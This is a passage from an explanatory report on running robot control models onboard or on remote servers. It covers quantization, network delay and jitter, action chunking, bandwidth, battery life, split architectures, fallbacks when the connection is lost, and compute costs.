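The simplest way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the model four times smaller and, where bandwidth limits speed, up to four times faster, but it introduces rounding errors. Xu and colleagues compared the actions of π0.5 before and after quantization, using a similarity score where 1 means the movements have the same direction. At 8 bits the score never fell below 0.998. At 4 bits it was usually above 0.99 but dropped to 0.93 in the worst case. They did not test whether the difference made the robot fail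 more often. A small deviation may be harmless when the robot is dropping a cup into a bin but serious when it is plugging in a cable.

Developers can also reduce the computation in each run, for example by cutting refinement steps or skipping the reasoning that some models write out before acting. In VLA-HWBench, skipping that reasoning made DeepThinkVLA 17 times faster on Thor, cutting its time from 2.4 seconds to 0.14. Xu and colleagues caution that developers need to test separately how such shortcuts affect task success.

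Distillation goes further by training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can learn the large one's behavior on tasks in its training data, but it has less capacity for everything else. This suggests that robots' onboard models will match larger ones first on routine work, where a maker can collect plenty of examples, and last in unfamiliar situations. NVIDIA's tests of Thor include a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its far larger R1 reasoning model. It generated 305 tokens a second across eight requests, but that speed doesn't show that it reasons as well as R1.

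Little has been documented about how long an ability takes to move from a data center onto a robot. Google DeepMind's onboard version came three months after its first robot model, but it was less capable, so that gap is a poor guide. π0.5 came out in April 2025, and by July 2026 Yang and colleagues had it producing actions ten times a second on an Orin. The model was small enough to fit from the start, so the delay of about fifteen months mostly reflects the time needed to write good software.

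World action models are the harder case. In July 2026, about five months after DreamZero appeared, NVIDIA announced Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind that runs on a Thor. The announcement gives no success rates, and the smaller version of DreamZero was clearly worse than the full one. To measure the lag properly, someone would have to record when a data-center model and an onboard model each first reached the same success rate on the same unfamiliar tasks. The published dates mostly show when a smaller model first ran on a robot's chip, which can be long before it works as well as the large one.

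## Can a robot wait for an answer over a network?

A robot arm can often wait a tenth of a second for new instructions, and in some tests a third of a second, because it still has movements left to carry out from the previous ones. A planner can wait a second or more. A connection that is usually fast but sometimes stalls causes more trouble than one with a steady delay. This is one reason a home robot may need its model onboard even if a factory robot doesn't.

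### Where the delay comes from

The delay that matters runs from when a camera takes a picture to when the arm acts on it. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) breaks down most of this delay for two robots that used a 3-billion-parameter VLA on a server, over a wired connection. On the mobile robot, the total was 139 milliseconds: 97 for the model, 21 for the network, 11 for resizing the images and about 10 for everything else. On the fixed robot, the total was 108 milliseconds, of which the network took only 7.

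These figures don't list camera delay separately. Chef Robotics, which makes food-handling robots, found that USB cameras add 5 to 30 milliseconds because their frames reach the computer at slightly irregular times. Compressing video to save bandwidth also adds delay, because the robot has to encode the video and the server has to decode it.

Every 100 kilometers between robot and server adds about 1 millisecond to the round trip, because light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. A data center 1,000 kilometers away therefore adds at least 10 milliseconds. Devanthro's operator in Shenzhen, more than 9,000 kilometers from the robot in Munich, had a delay of at least 90 milliseconds. Cables take detours, so actual delays are higher.

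The wireless link varies much more. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a study from UC Berkeley and Microsoft, measured round-trip times for small messages over a Wi-Fi 6 network. The round trip took a few milliseconds when the network was quiet. As the team added devices that each sent as much data as one of their robots, the average rose to nearly 25 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of up to 50. No neighboring network was interfering, so delays could be worse in an ordinary building.

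A request may also have to wait at the server. Pohland and colleagues ran π0.5 and a mapping program together on an A100, an older NVIDIA data-center processor. Each run of π0.5 took 75% longer with ordinary time-sharing, and 230% longer when both programs ran at once without limits. Reserving 90% of the processor for π0.5 cut the slowdown to 3%, but the mapping program then took more than three times as long per picture.

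| Part of the delay | Milliseconds | What makes it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera timing | 5 to 30 | Cameras that are out of step |
| Resizing images | 1 to 11 | More cameras, or a slower computer |
| Wi-Fi round trip | A few when quiet, about 25 on average when busy | Other devices sending video |
| Fiber round trip | 1 per 100 km | Indirect routes |
| Sharing a processor | About 2 to 140 for π0.5 on an A100 | Other programs without limits |
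| Running π0.5 | 60 on an A100, 144 on a Thor, 440 on an Orin | A slower chip, or untuned software |

By these figures, moving π0.5 from a Thor to an A100 saves 84 milliseconds, and a quiet Wi-Fi link and 1,000 kilometers of fiber would add back perhaps 15. However, the tuned software that Xu and colleagues tested ran π0.5 on a Thor in 44 milliseconds, faster than the A100 in these figures. Tuning would speed up the A100 too, but moving to one from a tuned Thor could save at most 44 milliseconds, and a busy Wi-Fi network can easily add that much delay.

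A robot hand moving at 1 meter per second travels 10 centimeters in 100 milliseconds, and about 14 centimeters in 139 milliseconds, the delay for Physical Intelligence's mobile robot. If somebody moves the cup it is reaching for during that time, the hand keeps heading for the old place. The delay does little harm if the cup stays where it was, since the old picture is still correct. Slowing the hand to 10 centimeters per second cuts the distance it travels in 100 milliseconds to 1 centimeter, but a slower robot gets less done, as Pohland and colleagues point out for factories and warehouses.

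### How a robot hides the delay

Action chunks let a robot keep moving while it waits. Physical Intelligence's chunks contain 50 movements and last one second. With its early models, including π0.5, the arm finished a chunk, stopped, and waited for the next one. These pauses slowed the work and were absent from the model's training recordings.

With asynchronous inference, the robot requests the next chunk of actions while it is carrying out the current one. But the new chunk may follow a different plan. The old one might move the hand toward a cup's handle and the new one toward its rim. Switching between them jerks the arm, and averaging them could send the fingers to a useless position in between.

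Physical Intelligence's solution, called real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. If the arm will make three movements before an answer arrives, the software copies those three from the old chunk to the start of the new one, and the model fills in the rest, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. The old chunk also influences the next few movements, but more weakly, so the model can still change them. The method works on models that generate actions by denoising, without retraining them.

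The company tested real-time chunking on six tasks, with ten runs of each, and added a delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds. The rate of successful work did not change, even at a total delay of more than a third of a second on the mobile robot. The stop-and-wait method got much slower, and averaging failed completely at both delays. Robots using real-time chunking also struck matches and plugged in Ethernet cables at delays above 300 milliseconds.

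The drawback is that the arm acts on old observations. At 50 movements a second, a delay of 340 milliseconds means that a new picture cannot affect the next 17 movements. The effect is larger for world action models such as DreamZero, whose chunks last 1.6 seconds on the AgiBot robot. If the arm uses the whole chunk, its last movements are based on pictures at least 1.6 seconds old. That may be fine when the robot is folding a towel alone in a room, but not when it is taking a glass from someone's hand.

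### Why rare delays can matter more than the average

Unpredictable variation in network delay is called jitter. The robot keeps moving normally if each answer arrives before the current chunk of actions runs out. If an answer arrives later, the arm stops mid-motion. Two networks with the same average delay can therefore affect a robot very differently.

For this reason, Chiam and colleagues judged their shared server by its slowest answers. When seven robots used one processor, 99% of answers came back within 1.16 seconds. Each chunk of movements lasted 1.6 seconds, and no robot ran out of movements during the test. But the margin was only 0.44 seconds, even though the test assumed a fast on-site network. The researchers also warn that a robot can briefly exceed its delay limit when it moves from one wireless access point to the next.

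Even rare failures add up, because robots make so many requests. According to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, π0 needs a new chunk of actions about twice a second, or 57,600 times in an eight-hour shift. If one answer in 10,000 came too late, the arm would still stall about six times per shift.

Pohland and colleagues found some direct evidence that variation in delay matters. They had a small wheeled robot drive around a corner and avoid an obstacle that was missing from its map. It succeeded every time with an Orin or a Thor onboard, but in only 70% of runs with the much smaller Orin Nano. Map updates took about the same time on average on all three chips, but single updates on the Nano sometimes took up to half a second, and those late updates caused the failures. The delay came from a chip, but a late answer over a network should affect the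 robot in the same way.

A dropout is worse, because no answer arrives and the chunk runs out. Chiam and colleagues therefore want every robot with a remote model to have a simple onboard controller as a fallback, a timer that detects missing answers, and a limit on how old a remote command may be.

### The Berkeley and Microsoft tests

Pohland and colleagues also tested how the choice of computer affects task success. Two low-cost robot arms had 70 seconds to pick up a roll of tape, pass it from one arm to the other and put it in a box. The π0.5 model controlled the arms, with real-time chunking to hide the delay. The team ran each setting 20 times.

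The arms succeeded in 80% of runs with either a remote A100 or a Thor, but in only 30% with an Orin. The Orin needed 440 milliseconds per chunk, so the arms often ran out of movements and their motion became visibly jerky. Most failures happened when an arm was picking up the tape or handing it over, when an error of a few centimeters is enough to drop it. Even successful runs took longer on the Orin, about 42 seconds compared with 34.

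The team then added network delay to a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop AI computer that served as a modest nearby server. With a delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way and a standard deviation of 15, the success rate fell from 80% to 70%. Replacing the Spark with an A100 raised the rate back to 80%, which suggests that a faster processor can make up for a slower network.

With 20 runs per setting, only the Orin result is firm. If the chips were equally good, a difference of 16 successes to 6 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The drop from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, so neither the drop nor the recovery is reliable evidence of a real difference. The equal scores also don't show that a Thor is as good as an A100, because 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 58%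 to 92%.

The obstacle test gives slightly more evidence that delay hurts performance. When the team added the same network delay, the success rate fell from 100% to 80%. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Physical Intelligence's results seem to conflict with those from the Berkeley and Microsoft tests, since its robots coped with far longer added delays. This is possibly because its added delay was fixed, while the delay in the other tests varied from moment to moment. The robots and tasks also differed. A direct test would give the same robot a steady delay and an uneven one with the same average, but neither group reports doing this.

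*Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's own summary on its research blog, reports that moving inference off the robot can improve task success. In the tape task, it did so compared with an Orin but not with a Thor.

The case for remote computing is clearer for models that don't fit on the robot. Together, the models for mapping, planning, navigation and handling objects needed about 50 GB of memory, more than the 32 GB on the team's Orin. DreamZero, not included in that total, needed over 120 GB. Without the optimizations described earlier, it took 19 seconds per run on a Thor and 6 on an A100. Both are far too slow to control an arm, so moving a model to a server helps only if the server is powerful enough.

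### How much data the cameras produce

A remote model needs a constant stream of images. Three cameras at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second produce about 660 megabits per second (Mbps) of raw data. Pohland and colleagues reduced this to about 100 Mbps with lossless compression. Even with that compression, ten such robots would need about a gigabit per second, which is more than many wireless networks can carry reliably.

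Ordinary video compression reduced the stream to 12 Mbps at high quality and 6.5 Mbps at a lower setting, but the arms then succeeded less often. The paper reports a loss of nearly 20%, which is only three or four runs out of 20, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A model trained on compressed video might lose less, but the team did not test this.

The mapping program found fewer objects when it received less data. From video at 20 Mbps, it identified 59 different objects in a laboratory. Halving the width and height of the pictures cut the data to 5.4 Mbps, and the program still found 85% of the objects. Sending one full-size picture a second instead of 15 cut the data to 1.8 Mbps, and the program found 71%.

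Unlike phones, robots send more data than they receive. Chiam and colleagues note that mobile chips have traditionally favored downloads, so a robot needs radios and antennas designed for uploading. It also needs good cameras, because noisy pictures compress poorly. Dim light makes pictures noisier, so a robot may need more bandwidth in a dim room than in daylight.

### What remote computing does for the battery

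Pohland and colleagues estimated how running the AI on a server would affect the battery life of Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm and a 216 watt-hour battery. Its motors and sensors draw about 30 watts. In the remote version, a Raspberry Pi that draws about 6 watts replaces the onboard AI computer and only passes data to the server. The robot then draws 36 watts and runs for six hours. With a large onboard computer, it could draw up to 160% more power, which would shorten its running time to about 2.3 hours.

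The team measured the computers' power use but calculated the battery life instead of running a robot until it stopped. The result also depends on the robot. Stretch 3 has light motors and a small battery, so its computer uses most of its power. If a remote link let the 400-watt humanoid in the earlier example replace its Thor with the 20-to-30-watt board that Chiam and colleagues suggest, it would run for just under seven hours instead of five.

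### A home robot that moved its model onboard

Sunday, an American startup, makes a mobile home robot called Memo that folds laundry. The company reportedly moved the model that controls Memo onto the robot in July 2026, after home Wi-Fi became a main cause of failure. Sunday's technical report from that month, *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), doesn't mention Wi-Fi or state where the model runs, so we can't use it to check how many failures the network caused.

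The report shows why even a fairly good network might not be good enough. Memo successfully folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes that were new to it. If network trouble had spoiled one more attempt in every hundred, failures would have roughly doubled. Occasional dropouts matter little when a robot fails a third of the time, but they become a leading problem once the model itself rarely fails.

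Garments also took a long time by network standards, with a median of 2 minutes and 13 seconds each. Sunday doesn't publish how often its model produces new movements, but a robot that queried a server twice a second would make about 270 requests per garment. If one answer in a thousand came too late, at random, almost a quarter of the garments would involve at least one stall. Memo could recover from many of these stalls because a shirt on a bed doesn't move while the robot waits.

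Memo's later results are consistent with the move having worked. The Chinese news report *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) describes a trial in 20 homes that autumn. Over several weeks, Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions and needed no remote operator for 99.8% of its working time. But the trial included no comparison with a remote model in the same homes, and Memo's model had also had months to improve. The robots evidently still had a connection, because people took control remotely for the other 0.2% of the time.

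Physical Intelligence accepts the network for a different reason. It expects the best robot models to keep growing along with their training data, and it doesn't want the computer in a mobile robot to limit their size. The two positions are compatible, because Sunday needs one household task to work almost every time with a model small enough to run on the robot, while Physical Intelligence is trying to find out how much a larger model can do.

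### Factories, homes and outdoor sites

Factories can have the best connections, because one owner controls the building, the access points and the devices that use them, and can put a server on the premises. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems found that such a server, reached over the newest Wi-Fi, answered up to three times as fast as a Thor in the robot, though they had limited the Thor to 70 watts, well below its maximum. Their server had four processors and handled up to 64 robots while meeting its deadlines for 98% of requests. A late answer is a problem only if the robot finishes its current chunk of actions before the answer arrives.

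But working sites are often less orderly than this. In a 2026 presentation to software engineers, Agility, whose humanoid Digit works in warehouses, listed being "on unreliable WiFi" among the basic facts about a robot. Metal shelves block signals, and a walking robot keeps moving between access points.

Private 5G, a mobile network that a company runs for its own site, can reduce these problems. The base station decides when each device transmits, and the operator can reserve capacity for robots. Pohland and colleagues built a small private network and found that settings that reduced delay also lowered the data rate, so an operator may have to choose between quick answers and more video. SoftBank's *Achieving stable Physical AI through dynamic AI processing offloading* (2026) describes a trial, run with the network maker Ericsson, of a system that controls the mobile connection and the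 outside computers together and can treat different kinds of traffic differently.

A nearby server removes the long-distance part of the delay and keeps working if the site loses its internet connection, but it does not fix a poor wireless link. How much the saved time matters depends on the task. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid sent pictures and questions to an 11-billion-parameter model. Answers took 1,600 milliseconds from a nearby server and 1,685 from a cloud service, a difference of 5%. Distance hardly mattered because writing the text took over 85% of the time on the nearby server. The two services probably ran on different chips, so the 85-millisecond difference does not measure distance alone. A nearby server is therefore useful mainly for privacy and reliability when the model is a planner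 that writes sentences, though the same saving would be large for an action model that answers in 60 milliseconds.

In homes, nobody manages the network for the robot. Walls weaken the signal, neighbors use the same channels, and the robot competes for bandwidth with televisions and video calls. Many home internet connections also upload much more slowly than they download. Most of them could carry a stream of 6.5 or 12 Mbps, but often not one of 100 Mbps. With a small server beside the router, the robot could avoid the internet connection, but it would still need Wi-Fi, which reportedly caused problems for Sunday.

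Outdoor robots usually depend on public mobile networks, which have coverage gaps that a robot's owner cannot fix by adding a mast. A slow link can also cancel the advantage of a faster remote processor, as 4G did in calculations by Jiang and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues call video streaming unreliable in places such as disaster zones, and Chiam and colleagues rule out remote inference where connectivity is poor. A search robot in a collapsed building therefore has to carry every model it needs to keep moving, though a larger remote model could help whenever the signal returns.

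## How can the work be divided between robot and server?

Designers have three main ways to divide the work. They can split a single model, with the first layers on the robot and the rest on a server. They can run the planning layer on the server and the action layer on the robot. Or they can give the robot a complete small model that calls a larger one when it has difficulty. A poor network affects a split model most. Remote planning can tolerate delays of a second or more, but the robot may still be unable to work if the connection stays down. A robot with a complete onboard model can at least attempt the whole task alone.

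### Cutting one model in two

The robot runs its camera images through the first layers of the model and sends the intermediate results to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. The robot needs the server for every new chunk.

The intermediate results can be large. In *ComVLA* (Liu, Poe and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter VLA turns two camera views into 512 tokens, or 1,088 kilobytes (KB) per control step. At the paper's 20 steps a second, that is about 174 Mbps. ComVLA uses the instruction to pick out the relevant tokens, such as those showing the bowl and the gripper, and sends as many as the connection allows. Sending 32 tokens cut the data to 68 KB per step, or about 11 Mbps, and lowered success in simulation only from 96.9% to 95.4%. With 16 tokens, success fell to 34.4%. A slightly worse connection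 can therefore take the robot from nearly normal performance to frequent failure.

The best place to split the model also depends on the network. In an example from *RoboECC* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 102 KB of intermediate results take 10 milliseconds to send over a good connection and 100 milliseconds over a slow one. The system keeps copies of the layers around the split on both the robot and the server, so it can move the split when the network slows down.

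Even so, the split gave only part of the server's speed advantage. One run of a VLA took 1,119 milliseconds on an Orin, 354 when divided between the Orin and an A100 server, and 151 on the A100 alone. This fits the calculation by Jiang and colleagues that splitting a model is always slower than running it all on the server. The robot held only 2 of the model's 14 GB, and the layers it held cannot produce movements without the rest.

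### Remote planning, local movement

A remote planner sends back guidance that the robot can keep using for a while. This may be a short text command (as in Hi Robot), a few points along a route, or a list of numbers that summarizes the task. The robot combines the latest guidance with its current sensor readings.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) describes CloudEdgeVLA, the clearest test of such summaries. The robot sends pictures and the instruction to a 7-billion-parameter model on a server, which returns "planning features", numbers that describe the task. Meanwhile, a small image encoder on the robot's side processes the current picture, and a small network combines the encoder's output with the planning features to produce movements. The robot uses whichever features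 arrived last, so it never waits for the server.

During training, the large model receives both current pictures and pictures up to 20 steps old, and with either, the whole system must produce the right movement for the present. This encourages the large model to encode things that stay true for a while, such as which object to pick up. The small encoder supplies what changes quickly, such as where the object is now.

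The researchers tested the system on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with random delays of up to 40 steps, or about two seconds at the usual 20 steps a second. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 64% to 78% of trials, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 92% to 98% without delay. VLASH, an earlier method that predicts where the robot will be when its instructions arrive, succeeded in at most 6.4%.

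Both parts of the design helped. On one group of tasks, with delays of up to 10 steps, an ordinary VLA of the same size succeeded 3.6% of the time. The success rate was 80.6% with only the training for delay, 84.6% with only the local encoder, and 94.2% with both.

The team then tested a real arm on putting a toy bear into a box, with ten trials per setting. With one second of added network delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in eight trials when the target was fixed and seven when someone moved it. VLASH failed every time. However, the "onboard" half ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, so the trial doesn't show how well it would run on a robot's chip. CloudEdgeVLA also doesn't measure how old its planning features are. If the link failed, it would keep acting on the last ones it received, so Peng and colleagues call for timestamps and a local fallback.

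Robots that drive can sometimes tolerate longer delays, because their destination rarely changes. In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) paired an 8-billion-parameter model on a workstation with a 76-million-parameter model on a wheeled robot. They tested the system in real buildings with delays of up to six seconds and reported a success rate 40% higher than earlier methods achieved.

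In a simpler interface, the server sends only points on a route, about three times a second in *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The robot records its position when it takes each picture, so it can work out where the points lie from where it is now, and it avoids obstacles using its own laser scanner. In simulation, it reached its goal 80% of the time with a steady delay and 76.7% of the time with long delays, lost messages and blackouts of one to two seconds. Following the points directly succeeded only 20% of the time even with the steady delay, so much of the benefit probably came from avoiding obstacles locally.

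### Moving to where the signal is

A robot that depends on a server can also change its route to stay connected. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, June 2026) simulates a small wheeled robot in a building with weak Wi-Fi in some corridors. The robot uploads 5 MB of observations, waits about six seconds for the remote model, and receives 10 KB describing its next waypoint, 5 to 6 meters ahead. At top speed, the robot takes 23 to 27 seconds to reach each waypoint.

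The robot uses a map of signal strength to choose where to send its next request. It needs enough signal there for the upload, and coverage further along the route when the answer is due. It may make a detour of up to four seconds to get there.

The new method reached the goal in 94.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the distance between waypoints. A robot that stopped at each waypoint to request the next one succeeded in only 33% to 42%. A robot that sent a request roughly every ten seconds, wherever it was, did better, at 78% to 98%. The new method also benefited from a perfect signal map in the simulation, which would not be available in a real building with moving people. When no answer comes, the robot waits at its waypoint, and the researchers leave a local fallback to future work.

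### Calling a larger model for hard cases

In the third arrangement, the robot normally sends nothing to the server. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) ran SmolVLA, a model of about half a billion parameters, as the robot's own model and π0.5 as the server's. Software on the robot checks for two signs of trouble: the scene looks unlike those in successful attempts, and the small model gives widely varying answers when run 16 times on the same picture. If both signs are strong enough, the arm opens its gripper and returns to its starting position, and π0.5 takes over for the rest of the task.

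The table shows success rates on LIBERO, with 300 to 500 trials per group.

| Tasks | Small model alone | Server model alone | Small model with handover | Requests saved by handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 83.8% | 96.8% | 94.4% | 77% |
| Different goals | 76.3% | 94.0% | 91.0% | 60% |
| Different layouts | 67.3% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 49% |
| Long tasks | 35.0% | 93.2% | 63.6% | 34% |

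On the tasks with different objects, one server could support about twelve robots instead of two. Handover worked much worse on long tasks, where π0.5 completed only 49% of the attempts it took over. By then, the small model had sometimes made an irreversible mistake, such as dropping an object out of reach, or had left too little time to finish. These results come from simulations that paused while the robot waited.

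A robot could call a general model or a person in the same way. Sunday's Memo already does something similar when a remote operator takes over.

### What happens when answers stop coming

The first safeguard is a limit on how old a remote instruction may be. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Takeshi Ando of Panasonic argues that a robot should treat a remote model's output as a proposal it can reject. Each proposal would have an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds, and a fallback such as stopping, retreating or asking for help. The robot's own controller would keep the final authority to stop.

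A fixed time limit is crude because an instruction goes out of date sooner when the arm moves fast. *ActECC* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how long a chunk stays usable from the arm's speed and acceleration. The robot delays its next request until there is just enough time left for an answer, which cut server calls from about 21 per task to 12. If the chunk expires first, the robot waits or starts a recovery movement.

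An event can also make an instruction obsolete at once. A University of Gothenburg thesis, *Assessment and Failure Recovery in Remote Vision-Language-Action Deployment*, describes a monitor that detects when the gripper has closed on nothing or an object has slipped. The robot then discards its remaining movements and requests new ones. In tests where the researchers deliberately caused empty grasps, this method raised π0.5's success rate from 32% to 100%.

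Regular messages called heartbeats can show whether the link between a robot and another computer still works. With Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, one or more computers must keep checking in with Spot, and the robot turns off its motors if any of them fails to. It can cut power immediately or sit down first. The company's *Robot Services* page recommends the gentler options because a sudden power cut makes the robot drop. Spot can also run without this service.

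A separate feature lets the owner choose a sequence of steps for Spot to take when it loses contact. In the example in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts walking back along its route after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down after 60. Spot can operate without a policy like this, so two identical robots can behave differently when they lose contact.

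*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for a robot that has no safe movement available. The robot stops, backs up to its last safe position, looks for a new plan and then asks a human to take over. Fixed rules that no learned model can override decide which movements are allowed. That seems wise, since the paper's best learned predictor still missed 14% of collisions. But a robot that had lost its connection couldn't reach the human either, so it would have only the earlier steps.

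### A robot carrying a pan of hot water

Suppose a humanoid is walking from the stove to the sink at half a meter per second, holding a pan of hot water. A server plans the robot's task and generates its movements in one-second chunks, while the robot handles balance and collision avoidance onboard. The timings below are invented, except for the expiry time, which is Ando's example, and the power cut, which follows the example for Spot.

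- **0 seconds:** The connection drops just after a new chunk arrives. The robot keeps walking normally. If a child runs in front of it, only the onboard sensors and controllers can react.
- **0.5 seconds:** The last instruction expires, after the robot has walked 25 centimeters. A simple onboard controller starts to slow it down while keeping the pan level, because halting abruptly could spill the water.
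- **1.5 seconds:** The robot comes to a standstill, another 25 centimeters further on. It holds the pan and tries to reconnect.
- **3 seconds:** If a delayed answer arrives now, the robot has to discard it, because the server computed it from a picture taken while the robot was walking. It needs to send a new picture first.
- **10 seconds:** There is still no connection. If the robot has only the simple controller, it keeps standing there with the pan. If it has a small VLA that has learned to put pans down, it looks for a clear counter. With a stronger onboard model, it walks on to the sink and empties the pan.
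- **25 seconds:** A rule that turns off the motors would make a robot that is still holding the pan collapse and spill the water. The maker has to ensure that the robot puts the pan down first, which requires some onboard skill.

A robot like this therefore needs some offline capability just to stop safely. Makers have a safety reason to add more, even if they would prefer to run everything on a server.

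### The same diagram can hide very different robots

Whoever runs the server has much more control over some of these kitchen robots than others, even though they all combine a large model on a server with a smaller controller in the body. If the server is switched off, the robot with the simple controller stops, while the one with the strong onboard model finishes the job and loses only the server's help with harder problems. How much a robot can do offline depends on how capable its onboard fallback is, although a heartbeat can force even a very capable robot to stop.

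The amount of onboard computing is a poor guide to how much a robot depends on the server. CloudEdgeVLA's local half runs all the time, but it always uses the server's planning features, and nobody has shown that it can do a task without them. In Nishio's system, the small model can attempt every task alone, but how much it depends on the server varies with the task. Without the server, success would fall from 94% to 84% on the tasks with different objects, and from 64% to 35% on the long tasks.

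A software update can also change how much a robot depends on its server without visibly changing the machine. Google DeepMind's onboard model, for example, became much better at controlling new robots between its first and second versions. A robot that can do little without its server today may be able to keep working without it a year later, even if its chip and system diagram are the same.

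## Which arrangement is cheaper, and who gains from it?

At late-2026 prices, a factory robot that works two shifts a day costs far less to run with its own chip than on a rented data-center processor. For a home robot that works two hours a day, the two options cost about the same. If its robots use a small model, a factory can probably spend even less by buying one server for about twenty of them to share. These costs are small compared with the value of a robot's work, so companies' other interests may matter more than the price of computing.

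### The break-even formula

A chip in the robot costs the same whether the robot works one hour a day or twenty, while the rent for a remote processor grows with the hours. The chip is therefore cheaper for a robot that works more than a certain number of hours a year:

break-even hours per year = (price of the onboard chip − price of the small computer that a remote robot still carries) × robots per processor ÷ (years of service × hourly rent)

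Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the full Jetson Thor module at $4,999 in orders of at least 1,000, and the much weaker Orin Nano, which could handle a remote robot's cameras and radio, at $399. NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* gives most Jetson modules an operating life of five years. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports a median rent of $9.32 an hour for a B300, a recent NVIDIA data-center processor, and Chiam and colleagues served seven robots with one B300. With these numbers, onboard computing is cheaper for a robot that runs more than about 690 hours a year.

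A factory robot that runs two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, works 4,000 hours, nearly six times the break-even point. A home robot used two hours a day works 730 hours a year, just above it.

The table shows the yearly cost per robot. The third row replaces the rent with the $2.26 an hour that owning a B300 costs a very large cloud company, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*. The last row spreads the $16,000 price of NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Pro server card over five years.

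| Arrangement | Factory robot, 4,000 hours | Home robot, 730 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Its own Jetson Thor | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A seventh of a rented B300 | $5,400 | $1,050 |
| A seventh of a B300, at a large cloud company's own cost | $1,370 | $320 |
| An owned server card, shared by 20 robots in the factory but by none at home | $240 | $3,280 |

These figures leave out network charges, staff, and the rest of the server around the card. They also leave out electricity for owned hardware, which costs little. A Thor running at its full 130 watts in the factory would use about $80 of electricity a year, assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

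The Thor in the first row would run a smaller model than the hardware in the second and third rows, because a Thor can't run a world action model like DreamZero at a useful speed. A seventh of a B300 has roughly the computing power of two Thors, and two Thors would cost $2,000 a year. Renting costs about half that for the home robot but still far more for the factory robot.

The rented price is also based on robots always coming in groups of seven and nobody paying for idle time. Reserving a B300 in advance lowers the median rent to $5.02 an hour, but the customer pays for nights and weekends too. For seven robots on two shifts, reserving costs about $6,300 per robot a year, which is more than renting by the hour.

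A company that serves many homes could share each reserved processor among more robots, because few of them would work at the same moment. If their work were spread evenly around the clock, one B300 could serve 84 home robots at about $520 a year each. But people will probably want the dishes done at similar times. If a third of the robots were working in the busiest hour, the processor could serve only 21, at about $2,100 each. Serving homes in several time zones would even out the demand but put some robots far from their processor.

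The cost of remote computing also depends on how often a robot calls the model. The Next Web's opinion piece *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already* calculates how many days of remote calls would cost as much as the onboard chip, by dividing the chip's price by the daily cost of the calls. When seven robots share a rented B300, one DreamZero chunk costs about 0.06 cents. If a robot made a million calls a day at that price, roughly the article's estimate for streaming every camera frame, its calls would cost as much as a Thor in eight days. If it asked only for plans, 300 times a day at the same price, that would take 76 years. Even if each plan cost ten times as much as a chunk, it would take more than seven years, longer than the chip's operating life. A remote planner is therefore cheap for almost any robot, but a remote action model is cheap only for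 robots that work little or share a processor efficiently.

### The SemiAnalysis test

The seven-robot figure comes from the shared-server test by Chiam and colleagues. They ran DreamZero on a real B300 with most of NVIDIA's speed-ups, including 4-bit weights. The processor could serve up to seven robots before answers took longer than the 1.6 seconds of motion in each chunk.

The processor served the robots one after another. A single DreamZero request already keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy, so combining several requests saves no time. VLAs such as π0 are limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic, so a processor can serve more robots by reading the weights once for several of them.

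One B300 may serve fewer than seven robots even with DreamZero. To make the model fast enough, the researchers cut its denoising to a single pass, but without the retraining that NVIDIA used for its one-pass version. They did not test whether the shortened model still controls a robot well. If robots needed NVIDIA's four-pass version, which takes more than twice as long, one B300 could serve only about three of them, and the rent per robot would more than double.

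The test also assumed an on-site network with a 10-millisecond delay, whereas the rents above are for processors in data centers. A steady extra delay of 50 milliseconds would fit within the margin, but an occasional stall of half a second would not.

SemiAnalysis then compares the cost of one server containing eight B300s with that of 56 Thors, leaving out the parts that the robots have in common. Only paying subscribers can see the result, but the published prices allow a rough estimate. The Thors would cost about $280,000. At $2.26 an hour each, the eight B300s would cost about $790,000 to own and run for five years, or about $360,000 if other customers paid for the hours when the robots were idle. On these numbers, the server is worth buying only if the robots earn more with the larger model than with the small one.

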